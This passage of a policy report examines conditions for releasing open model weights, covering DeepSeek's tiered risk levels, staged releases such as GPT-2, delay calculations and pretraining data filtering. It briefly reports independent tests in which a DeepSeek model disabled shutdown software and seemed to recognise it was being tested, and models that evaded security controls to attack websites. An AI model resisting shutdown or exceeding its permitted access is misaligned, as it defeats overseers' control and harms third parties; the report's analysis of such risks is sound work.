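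The company then compares the candidate in each area with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading hosted models. The candidate's overall ranking doesn't count because, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains, a model can trail the leaders in general and still be worryingly good at one task.

| Level | Position in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
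| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The usual evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the leading hosted models | Red-line analysis, strict protective measures and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading hosted models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

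Every model considered for download must also be tested without service safeguards. At L2, DeepSeek says it will consider a staged release and will prefer protective measures that still work after publication.

Few release conditions still limit misuse once users have downloaded the weights. The licence's terms of acceptable use still apply, but they are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence prohibited this. A model card, which describes a model and its tests, helps honest users deploy the model safely but does not stop anyone else from misusing it. The model's own training remains in the weights, but users can cheaply undo the part that teaches it to refuse.

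DeepSeek also prepares a risk estimate for each kind of harm it has identified. 程 lists five things that staff must record:

- how severe the harm would be
- how likely it is
- how uncertain the estimate is, and why
- the marginal contribution, meaning what this release adds
- the cumulative contribution

The last item matters because a release can add very little and still be one of many that together add a lot.

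DeepSeek says it will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It can also keep the model hosted. The company assesses hosted access and weight release separately, so approval for the website or API does not cover publishing the weights. Exame notes that DeepSeek has not announced the closure of any particular model.

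A new ethics committee makes the decision at L2 and L3. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says the committee must have at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice chairpersons, from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed. So the people who approve a release work for the company that wants to make it, and some work on the product.

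### What other developers have promised

Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November 2026. When it introduced the model, it said it did not want any weights it publishes to advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express.

If "absolute frontier" includes hosted models, which is the natural reading, the condition compares a release with the most capable model anywhere. An open model could then surpass every other open model and still comply, as long as some hosted model was more capable. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a record of finding software flaws. Once another developer has a hosted model that is better at hacking than Mythos, Moonshot could publish weights as capable as Mythos without extending the frontier.

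Moonshot left hacking material out of K3.1 Pro's training to limit the model's cyber abilities. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. But K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor, and nobody outside the company had verified the results. Both comparisons are with Moonshot's own models, so they don't show where K3.1 Pro stands relative to the frontier. The principle is also only an aim, and it covers just one of DeepSeek's four areas.

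OpenAI used a fixed threshold as its condition for releasing gpt-oss, the High level in its Preparedness Framework. Özcan and colleagues report that the company first said it would test the model under the framework, then delayed the release over safety concerns. They thought this might set a precedent for other open releases. They also note that the framework is internal and voluntary, with no outside oversight.

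Meta also had a framework when it released the weights of Llama 4 in 2025, but it did not publish an assessment of the models against that framework, and the framework did not commit it to doing so. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Llama 4 had met Meta's conditions. Mistral, the French developer of open models, had published only a framework for moderating user inputs, with no further testing of abilities. A user who has the weights can run the model without that moderation.

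In its statement that it evaluates its open models before launch, Google commits to testing them but does not specify which results would stop a release.

### Access between open and closed

Most of these rules end in a choice between publishing the weights and keeping them, but *Beyond the Binary* offers more options. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would leave most models open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. They compare this with medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which admit approved users and hold them to security standards.

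Other researchers could experiment with a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without receiving its weights. But some future models may not be safe to share at any level of access, which would leave most of the world without them.

The comparison with medical databases is imperfect. A leak is permanent in both cases, but leaked weights would give everyone the model, which is the outcome the restriction exists to prevent. A sandbox avoids this problem but gives researchers less freedom and imposes continuing costs on whoever runs it. The scheme also has no numerical thresholds, which Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop. For now, it describes what to do with a dangerous model without defining which models are dangerous.

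### Which models each rule would stop

The rest of this section uses invented scores to show the differences. Suppose a single score measures how dangerous a model is. The best open model scores 40, the best hosted model scores 55, and the red line is 60. Four candidates score 38, 48, 57 and 62.

| Rule | 38 | 48 | 57 | 62 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison only: at most 5 above the best open model | Publish | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
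| Red line only | Publish | Publish | Publish | Withhold |
| DeepSeek | L1: publish after the usual evaluation | L2: publish if the analysis and the committee allow it | L3: publish only if 3 points are a sufficient margin | L3: withhold |
| Moonshot, for cyber abilities | Publish | Publish | Withhold | Withhold |
| *Beyond the Binary*, with its threshold at 60 | Publish | Publish | Publish | Vetted researchers, sandbox or nobody |

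The comparison with open models is the strictest rule here. It rules out releasing a model that scores 48, well short of the red line, because 48 is a big jump from the open models' 40. A developer who used this rule alone would withhold a model that is safe by the developer's own red line.

Now suppose a company launches a hosted model that scores 65, and nobody publishes any weights. Moonshot's aim would permit the release of the model that scores 62, since 65 is the new frontier. Under DeepSeek's policy, the models at 57 and 62 both drop from L3 to L2. The red-line analysis should still block the release of the model at 62. But the explicit requirement for a documented safety margin applies at L3, so the model at 57 now has an easier test to pass, although the model itself has not changed.

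This matters because open models usually trail hosted ones. The gap was some months on cyber tasks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. A developer whose models trail like this would rarely reach L3 for hacking, however dangerous its models became, and would face most of its difficult decisions at L2.

### Five small steps

At the starting point, the best open model scores 40 and the red line is 60. Developers follow a comparison rule that lets each release exceed the best open model by 5 points, and they take turns using the full allowance.

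| Release | Score | Added by this release | Added since the start | Distance to the red line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 45 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Second | 50 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Third | 55 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Fourth | 60 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Fifth | 65 | 5 | 25 | 5 past it |

Each of the five releases passes the comparison, but the fifth is above the red line. All five developers can truthfully say that they added only a little. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI warned about this problem, and it gets worse because nobody can recall published weights, so the level of the best open model never falls.

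With a fixed line, the fourth release would not happen, because it reaches 60. If developers also had to keep a safety margin of 10 points, the third would not happen either, and the series would end at 50.

Under a cumulative limit, developers instead measure every release from the original 40, whatever anyone has published since, and agree on a maximum total increase. If that maximum is 15 points, the limit is in effect 55, which the third release reaches and the fourth exceeds. The advantage is that developers can set the limit without knowing exactly where serious danger begins, as long as they agree that the starting level was tolerable.

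The count has to include every developer's releases, though. If five developers each publish one of these models and count only their own contribution, each records 5 points out of 15. DeepSeek asks its staff to record a cumulative contribution, and that entry serves its purpose only if it covers other companies' models as well as DeepSeek's.

A single careless release can do the same damage faster. Suppose the best open model scores 40, and a developer publishes one that scores 58 without any testing. A careful developer following the comparison rule may then publish a model that scores 63, which crosses the line in one step.

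The careless release also changes DeepSeek's levels. Before it, a candidate scoring 57 was L3 because the best hosted model scored 55. The candidate now scores below the strongest open model, so it is L1 and needs only the usual evaluation. If the careless release had scored 70, a model scoring 65 would be L1, and DeepSeek could publish it without analysing it against the red line.

DeepSeek might still stop that model at the risk estimate, because it says it will not proceed when the remaining risk is unacceptable. But L1 models don't go to the ethics committee, so this would depend on the staff who write the estimate. DeepSeek could close most of this gap by requiring red-line analysis whenever a model's own results approach a red line, whatever its level.

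Releases without published tests are common enough to matter. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability a few weeks after OpenAI published gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. The companies may have tested the models privately, but a competitor deciding what to release next could not have known.

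### Is marginal risk the right question?

The argument for comparing a model with those already released is that an attacker will use a better model if one is available to download, so withholding the weaker one protects nobody. Withholding it does hinder a hospital that wanted to run a model on its own machines, or a researcher who wanted to study how the model works.

Comparing two models is also easier than applying a red line. Both can be given the same test, and if it imitates a real attack poorly, it does so for both. To use a red line, a developer has to know which score corresponds to serious real-world danger, and the science is not yet good enough to tell. A developer that guesses too low will withhold useful models for years.

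This argument holds when two open models have the same abilities, cost the same to run and are equally easy to alter, because releasing the second then adds almost no risk. The argument weakens as the models become less alike, and a test of ability can miss differences that matter.

A model's size affects how many people can run it. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models on Hugging Face in 2025 were about 400 times as large as others. Suppose the strongest open model needs a rack of specialised hardware, and a new model is nearly as capable but runs on a laptop. DeepSeek's criteria would put the new model at L1 because it is less capable, yet it would give dangerous abilities to many people who could not run the larger one.

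Hosted models are an even less suitable comparison, because attackers can't use them freely. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 and Moonshot's reference to the absolute frontier show that the ability exists somewhere, but not that attackers already have it. Matching a hosted model can be a useful warning sign, as in DeepSeek's L3, where it brings more scrutiny, but it is a bad reason for allowing a release.

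The argument that withholding a model protects nobody also considers only one release at a time. It is true of each model in the series of five, but together the developers have raised the best open model from 40 to 65. A sensible use of marginal risk would be to waive extra work for a model that is clearly weaker than an equally accessible one, while still applying a fixed line or a cumulative limit to every release. Some developers would then have to withhold models that add almost nothing to the danger, even after a competitor had ignored the line. They would understandably object, and a few companies have written exceptions for that situation.

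### Who chooses the reference set

In all these cases the developer chooses which models to compare with, and that choice can determine the result. When DeepSeek has the strongest open model, it will compare its next model with its own last one, so each release raises the threshold below which the next one counts as L1.

Timing also matters, as OpenAI's changing reference set for gpt-oss showed. OpenAI had good reason to add its rivals' new models, since an attacker could have downloaded them too. But a developer whose model fails the comparison in June can publish the same model in September if another developer has released a comparable one by then. Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI's approach as based on "a moving target", tied to internal frameworks and lacking external oversight. The last criticism is a bit too harsh, since METR and others reviewed OpenAI's method, although none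 of them could stop the release.

Comparisons between models also depend on what is measured. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1 was freely available, and that July its updated version scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues see this as one company withholding for safety reasons what another gives away. They admit that the benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed measures of risk, and a model can be better at mathematics and general coding without being better at biology. DeepSeek's separate grades for each risk area address this problem if the tests in each area are good.

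Developers also need to test the reference models as hard as the candidate. OpenAI tested its own model harder than its rivals' models, which errs on the side of caution. If a developer tests the reference models harder instead, their scores rise, and its own model has to score higher before anyone looks more closely.

A developer could remove much of this freedom by publishing a dated list of the reference models and their scores before it tests the candidate. It could still add a model that appeared later, but it would report the estimate with and without that model.

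### How wide is a safety margin?

DeepSeek requires a margin at L3 but doesn't give a number for it. 程 lists how to quantify the margin from a red-line analysis as an open problem.

Part of the difficulty is that DeepSeek's red lines describe dangers rather than mark points on a scale. They follow version 2.0 of a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to 观察者网. The four risk areas have five types of red line between them, and each describes a danger by its setting, the source of the threat and the abilities that would make it possible. Staff can check whether a model meets such a description, but it is less clear what it means for a model to be a certain distance from meeting it. In practice, the margin will probably be a written argument that one of the three elements is missing, or that the model would fail at a necessary step.

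According to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek says that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on a developing international discussion. Experts can disagree widely about where the risks lie. *Beyond the Binary* compares two reports on AI and biological weapons, by the US National Academies of Sciences and the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Both concluded that the systems of the time still required substantial biological expertise. But the National Academies studied specialised design tools and found that they could not create a pandemic pathogen by themselves, while RAND studied general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance. Two committees that each relied on a different report could put the same red line in quite different places.

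Even with a numerical scale, the size of the gap alone means little. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model scores 52 and the line is 60. The measured margin is 8 points, but if the test could be wrong by 6, only 2 are certain. If better software around the model then adds 5 points over the next two years, the model could be over the line on somebody's computer, and its developer couldn't do anything about it.

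For a hosted model, the allowance for later improvement can be small because the developer can test again and tighten access. DeepSeek plans to repeat its assessments at major updates and watch for problems after release. These checks can improve its next model, but people who have the old weights will keep them.

### Who can check the decision

DeepSeek's policy calls for traceable written records at L3, according to Yicai Global. Written records are better than unrecorded conversations because an auditor or a court could later ask to see them. But these records are internal, and the company plans to publish summaries of its test results and its reasons for release. Readers will see DeepSeek's account of the margin but have to trust the company about the analysis behind it.

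DeepSeek has brought in outsiders for some of the testing, commissioning Concordia AI to assess its V4-Pro-0813 model. Concordia published its report on 25 November 2026. It is well qualified to apply DeepSeek's red lines because it helped write the framework behind them. But that role, and having DeepSeek as a client, make it less well placed to say that the lines are wrong.

Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 through the public API, without funding, free computing or special access from the company, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being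 tested.

Tests like these can show that a company has missed something about loss of control, but outsiders can't use them to judge whether a release met the company's conditions, because they don't have the red-line analysis or know what margin the committee accepted. The tests also come late, since independent groups normally get access when everyone else does, and by then a release of open weights can't be reversed.

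Most models get less public scrutiny than this. The Bulgarian article cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. The analysis found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31 models.

Özcan and colleagues would give government AI safety institutes a larger role in setting these conditions. The institutes would develop thresholds and testing methods, and developers could present a safety case, a structured argument that links specific claims about a model to the evidence for them. An outsider can dispute a specific step in that argument, which is hard to do with a company's general assurance that the margin is sufficient. Where the evidence is too sensitive to publish, the institutes could work with intelligence and biosecurity agencies and pass on guidance without the details.

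However, the institutes have different priorities. Özcan and colleagues describe Britain's as strongly committed to the most capable models and Singapore's as more concerned with particular applications. If each institute sets its own conditions for releasing weights, a developer could look for the most lenient one, and people everywhere could then download the weights.

For now, developers enforce their own conditions. 刘 doubts that they will keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek will face that conflict when one of its models reaches L2 or L3 and a rival is about to publish. The committee would then have to withhold a finished model that its colleagues have spent months building, based on a margin that nobody outside the company can see.

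## Delaying release and widening access in stages

A developer with doubts about a finished model can delay publishing the weights and meanwhile let people use the model in ways the developer can still control. The delay is only worthwhile if the developer uses it to look for problems or other people use it to prepare for the release. OpenAI made the best-documented attempt in 2019, when it took nine months to release GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it.

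### GPT-2's nine months

GPT-2 is weak by today's standards, but it could write coherent paragraphs, which was unusual in 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. In February 2019, *Better Language Models* announced that OpenAI would withhold the full model and publish a much smaller version, as an experiment in responsible disclosure. OpenAI had trained four sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the weights), and it published them one at a time.

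| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Text samples from all four sizes, for training detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the process and a model agreement for sharing weights with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detector for GPT-2's text |

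*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that larger versions of GPT-2 tended to write more reliably, so OpenAI could release a small version and see what happened before deciding about the next. Four academic partners also studied the models, either on a copy held under a legal agreement or through a secure connection.

OpenAI's staff also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to the press coverage in February and which had declined by mid-May. A few people had explicit plans, but the staff saw no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. They acknowledged that governments and skilled criminals would be much harder to detect.

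The research gave mixed results. Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI said the small gap between the last two made it more inclined to release the largest. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text, but the company thought a detector in everyday use would need to catch 99.9% or more.

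In August OpenAI had said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan for the largest version. It released the largest version as planned. Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI said it kept to its staged plan to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

Two master's students at Brown University published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy before OpenAI released the original, some time between August and November. Neither had worked on language models before. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training the copy cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. They reasoned that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a copy but changed his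 mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI spoke to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the delay depended on other people choosing not to publish, though they had made no commitment to OpenAI.

### How the meaning changed

The stages of GPT-2's release differed only in the size of the model, and each was irreversible because anyone could keep the version OpenAI had published. In most staged releases now, the developer hosts a single model, starts with a few users or functions, and adds more. "Staged release" has therefore become a vaguer term. A company might use it to mean a month with selected customers, a cap on requests, or a launch without fine-tuning.

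A developer that hosts a model can still change its mind at any stage before it publishes the weights, but it has to keep them from leaking. In 2022 Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### What the developer can still reverse

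| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | Access and the model itself, unless someone steals the weights |
| Selected testers | Chosen researchers, defenders or companies | Access, but not what testers have learned |
| Hosted access with limits | Approved customers, or everyone with some functions blocked | Access, limits and the model itself |
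| General hosted access | Anyone with an account | The same, but withdrawal disrupts more people |
| Smaller open model | Anyone can download a weaker version | Decisions about the larger model only |
| Full weights | Anyone can download the model | Nothing about copies already downloaded |

A model can do permanent harm even when nobody outside the company has access to it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had evaded security controls and attacked other organisations' websites, according to Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg. A company can't undo such an attack by switching off the model.

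Testers chosen by a developer may go easy on it because they want access to its next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access, so that testers wouldn't lose their place for reporting unflattering results. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its gpt-oss write-up, which suggests why such a board would be useful.

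A developer that hosts a model can limit who uses it or which functions they can use. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI also limited functions in GPT-6 Astra, which it began rolling out on 3 September 2026. OpenAI said that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. If those testers misuse the abilities or find that the model is more dangerous than expected, OpenAI can withdraw those abilities.

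Some companies also host fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, lets users train a model with their own data and methods while the weights stay on the company's computers. The company accepts that this allows more serious misuse than only letting them send requests to a model. But it can still monitor customers and cut them off, so it places Tinker between ordinary hosted access and open weights.

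Hosted access also has effects that a developer can't reverse. Attackers keep any code a model has written for them. Competitors can train their own models on its replies, a technique called distillation. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* raises the possibility that Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, was partly produced through distillation. If so, hosting a strong model may shorten the time until a comparable one is available to download.

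A developer also needs rules for moving from one stage to another. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, found that companies mostly made these decisions ad hoc. For example, OpenAI's framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. Kembery and Reed want each company to state in advance when it would grant or withdraw each kind of access for each group of users. Where the evidence is unclear, they suggest a sustained trial on a closely monitored API, and they urge particular caution about downloadable weights.

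### Are the defences ready?

Most release rules concern the model. In its July 2026 post, Thinking Machines also asks whether the people and systems around the model are ready for it. The company describes this readiness as several layers of defence, such as organisations that patch their systems early, teams that catch attacks in progress, and research on using AI for defence.

Defenders need to work with capable models to build these layers, but any new user might misuse them. Thinking Machines would therefore start with the people most likely to help, giving defenders early access to find and fix weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model into tools that detect attacks, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internal workings. Before releasing any weights, the company would give the public monitored access to see what kinds of misuse people attempted.

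At each step the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. Thinking Machines says the stages are "not a fixed sequence" and need not end with open weights. The approach also leaves room for later release, because a model that is too risky to publish today may be safe to publish once defences have improved.

Nobody has said how to measure readiness, which is the weak point of this approach. Thinking Machines lists this among its open questions, along with what evidence should justify the next stage and what should stop it, and promises a more detailed framework. Without a measure, a company in a hurry can call the world ready whenever it likes. For cyberattacks, one candidate would be the share of affected systems that their owners have patched, which people can at least count.

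### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 as a hosted model, on its website, in its apps and through its API. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the full weights by 4 November, and the company met that deadline. IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署，2.8 万亿级 MoE 模型能力再进阶* (2026) reported that Huawei gave 4 November as the date the weights were published. On 5 November, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the files were on Hugging Face.

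There is no sign that anything learned in those 11 days changed the release. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, which IT之家 published when the weights came out, gives the model the same score on Moonshot's own hacking test as it had at launch. Moonshot may have watched for misuse and found nothing alarming. The preparation that did become public was by Huawei, which analysed the model in advance so that customers could run it on Huawei's chips from the first day. That work is useful for running the model but does not help people defend against it.

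Moonshot had followed the same pattern with Kimi K3, announcing it in mid-July and releasing the weights later that month. British and American government institutes jointly tested K3's hacking ability. According to The Decoder, its safeguards did not stop it from writing attack code, although it was well behind the leading American models. The test was already public when The Decoder covered the release of the weights. Moonshot could have known about the weak safeguards in time to withhold the weights, if that was a reason to do so, but its rivals' open models also had removable safeguards.

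Alibaba stopped one stage earlier. On 16 November it launched its most capable model, Qwen4-Max, only through its API. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* quotes a promise that smaller open models from the series would follow "soon", with no sizes, licence or date. This arrangement, shown in the fifth row of the table above, leaves Alibaba free to improve, restrict or withdraw the large model.

Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the launch with those of earlier Qwen flagships. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Qwen3-Max from September 2025 as available only through an API, so the change is less sharp than Stan suggests. Alibaba's motive is uncertain. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* mentions upgraded security measures and wider worries about open models, and Ding and Anderson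 connect the launch with a Chinese proposal to restrict exports of hacking tools. But Alibaba also charges for the API, which gives it a commercial reason not to give its best model away.

### How much time a delay gains

A delay stops gaining time once attackers can download something just as good from someone else. So the time gained is at most the shorter of two periods:

- the delay itself
- the time until another developer publishes a comparable model

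If a developer waits 120 days to release a model and a rival publishes an equally capable one after 45, the delay gives defenders at most 45 extra days. The benefit may be smaller, because it depends on defenders using that time.

To compare the benefits of different delays, suppose a new model makes a set of known software flaws easy to exploit, and owners patch half of the remaining exposed systems every 30 days (an invented rate). After *t* days, the share of systems still exposed is 0.5^(*t*/30).

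| Time gained | Share of systems still exposed |
| --- | --- |
| 11 days, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro | 78% |
| 45 days, when a rival cuts a longer delay short | 35% |
| 120 days | 6% |
| 210 days | Under 1% |

Real patching is probably slower toward the end. If owners never patch a fifth of the systems, 25% are still exposed after 120 days instead of 6%. The days also count only from when defenders know what to fix. Still, with most changes to these numbers, eleven days would be too short for most owners to do anything, and four months would be long enough for many.

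Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated on 29 May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests into one measure of general ability. The average gap on that index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag depends on the test. It was about seven months on Epoch's test of whether models understand photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

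The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The low end comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The high end comes from longer exercises, including a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the longer exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

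AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare. The developer of a leading hosted model gains roughly this much time by never publishing the weights, since other developers' open models catch up anyway. At the invented patching rate, 6% of systems would still be exposed after four months. But AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in two hosted models in April 2026. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

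For a developer like Moonshot, which already competes with other open models, the relevant period is usually much shorter. It ends when another open model catches up, and one may have done so already. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test, above K3.1 Pro's 81.0%. If attackers could already download that version, the 11 days did not delay their access to the skills this test measures. But K3.1 Pro did look like a step forward for open models on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. It scored 74.7%, compared with 54.4% for Z.AI's open GLM-5.3 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, according to IT之家.

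Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max does little to delay public access to a model with similar ordinary programming skills. On DeepSWE, a coding test, Alibaba reported 75.7% for Qwen4-Max and 75.5% for K3.1 Pro, whose weights had already been public for 12 days. Withholding Qwen4-Max could still matter if it is much better than K3.1 Pro at something dangerous that a coding test doesn't measure.

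Not everyone who can download a model can run it. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, so it won't run on one home computer. A criminal group that can rent servers can use the model on the first day, while someone with a laptop has to wait for a smaller model of similar ability. Alibaba has promised smaller versions, which may shorten the wait for the least skilled attackers even while the flagship stays closed.

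### Do small improvements need stages?

Because few new models are far better than the last one, some people conclude that most releases don't need stages. The calculation above supports this conclusion when a comparable model can already be downloaded, because staging then gains no time.

But a developer has to know that the improvement is small. OpenAI could say this about the last step of GPT-2 because Cornell had measured the difference between 6.72 and 6.91, and OpenAI had those results because it had waited. Tests before release can also miss abilities that thousands of users then find within weeks. A hosted stage lets the developer find out while it can still respond.

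Even if a hosted model is only slightly better than the previous one, releasing its weights would remove every filter and account check at once. The case for a stage is therefore strongest just before the weights are released, and it gets stronger as models approach a red line, where a small improvement in ability could matter a great deal.

### When the date is already fixed

Moonshot announced the deadline for releasing K3.1 Pro's weights on the day it launched the hosted model. Critics of fixed dates would say this makes the hosted stage a formality, since the company told its customers what would happen before it had learned anything from that stage. A known date may also make the stage less useful as a test. Someone planning serious misuse has little reason to try it on a monitored service when unmonitored weights are 11 days away, so a lack of misuse during the hosted stage is weaker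 evidence of what will happen after the release.

A fixed release date lets researchers book time to examine the weights, as AISI planned to do with Kimi K3. It also lets hardware companies prepare and defenders know how long they have. Finally, it protects users from a company that keeps promising open weights and never delivers, while Alibaba's promise of "soon" does not.

An unchanged release plan doesn't prove that the developer failed to check for problems during a stage. OpenAI's plan for GPT-2 didn't change, although OpenAI had outside partners, monitored forums and published what it found. If a developer checks carefully and finds nothing, the release goes ahead just as it would have if nobody had checked. Outsiders can tell the two cases apart only if the developer says beforehand what it will check and what would make it stop, and publishes the results afterwards.

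A developer can do all this and still set a release date. It could announce 4 November as the earliest day for releasing the weights and list the findings that would postpone it, such as a new hacking ability or a serious flaw that software makers have not yet patched. It could also let someone outside the company confirm that there were no such findings. OpenAI came close to the first step in August 2019, when it gave a rough date of "a few months" and warned that new findings might change it. Moonshot said only that the weights "will be released by Nov 4".

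## Removing dangerous abilities before release

Delaying a release gives defenders time but doesn't change what the model can do. A developer can also keep the model from learning the most dangerous skills, so that anyone who later removes its refusals gets a less dangerous model.

### Refusing and not knowing

Suppose two models both refuse to answer a question about making a biological weapon. One was trained on material about the subject and then trained to refuse, while the other never saw that material. On a hosted service the difference hardly matters as long as the refusals hold. It matters much more when people can download the weights, because they can remove the refusals in minutes. The first model will then answer the question, but the second will still lack the information to answer it reliably.

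OpenAI's gpt-oss was well informed. Its biology scores jumped when OpenAI removed the refusals, even without any extra training in biology.

Refusals are easy to remove partly because developers add them late in training. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage, and Casper and colleagues say that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues' 2023 explanation that later training rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually just puts a thin "wrapper" over them, so a little more training can bring them back.

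Developers can instead avoid teaching the model the dangerous skill, but then legitimate users don't get it either. A developer can relax a hosted model's refusals for a vetted virologist, but it can't provide knowledge that the model never acquired.

### How data filtering works

A language model learns in stages, and hazardous material can enter at each one. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Many developers add mid-training, a shorter stage with more carefully chosen text. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and complete tasks. For models that use tools, much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. A developer who wants to keep a model from learning to hack therefore has to check these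 tasks as well as the text.

A developer has to define hazardous material before searching for it. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves, rather than looking for actual weapons instructions. The questions cover six topics, including virology and gene editing. A filter based on this definition won't remove subjects outside it.

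Pretraining data can contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so O'Brien and colleagues searched it with a quick check followed by a more careful one. They had a language model compile a list of key terms from 24,453 relevant documents, and a program flagged any text with at least two of them. This caught 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Because a word like "pathogen" also appears in much harmless medical writing, a small model trained on 198,184 labelled examples then reviewed the flagged documents. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, and the reviewing model used 0.83% as much computing as training the main model.

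The researchers used two filters to remove the material. The strict filter discarded everything flagged by the first check, without a second check. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training ones. The milder filter made the same cut in pretraining but used the second check to keep harmless documents in mid-training, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so a filtered model could not score lower just because it had trained for less time.

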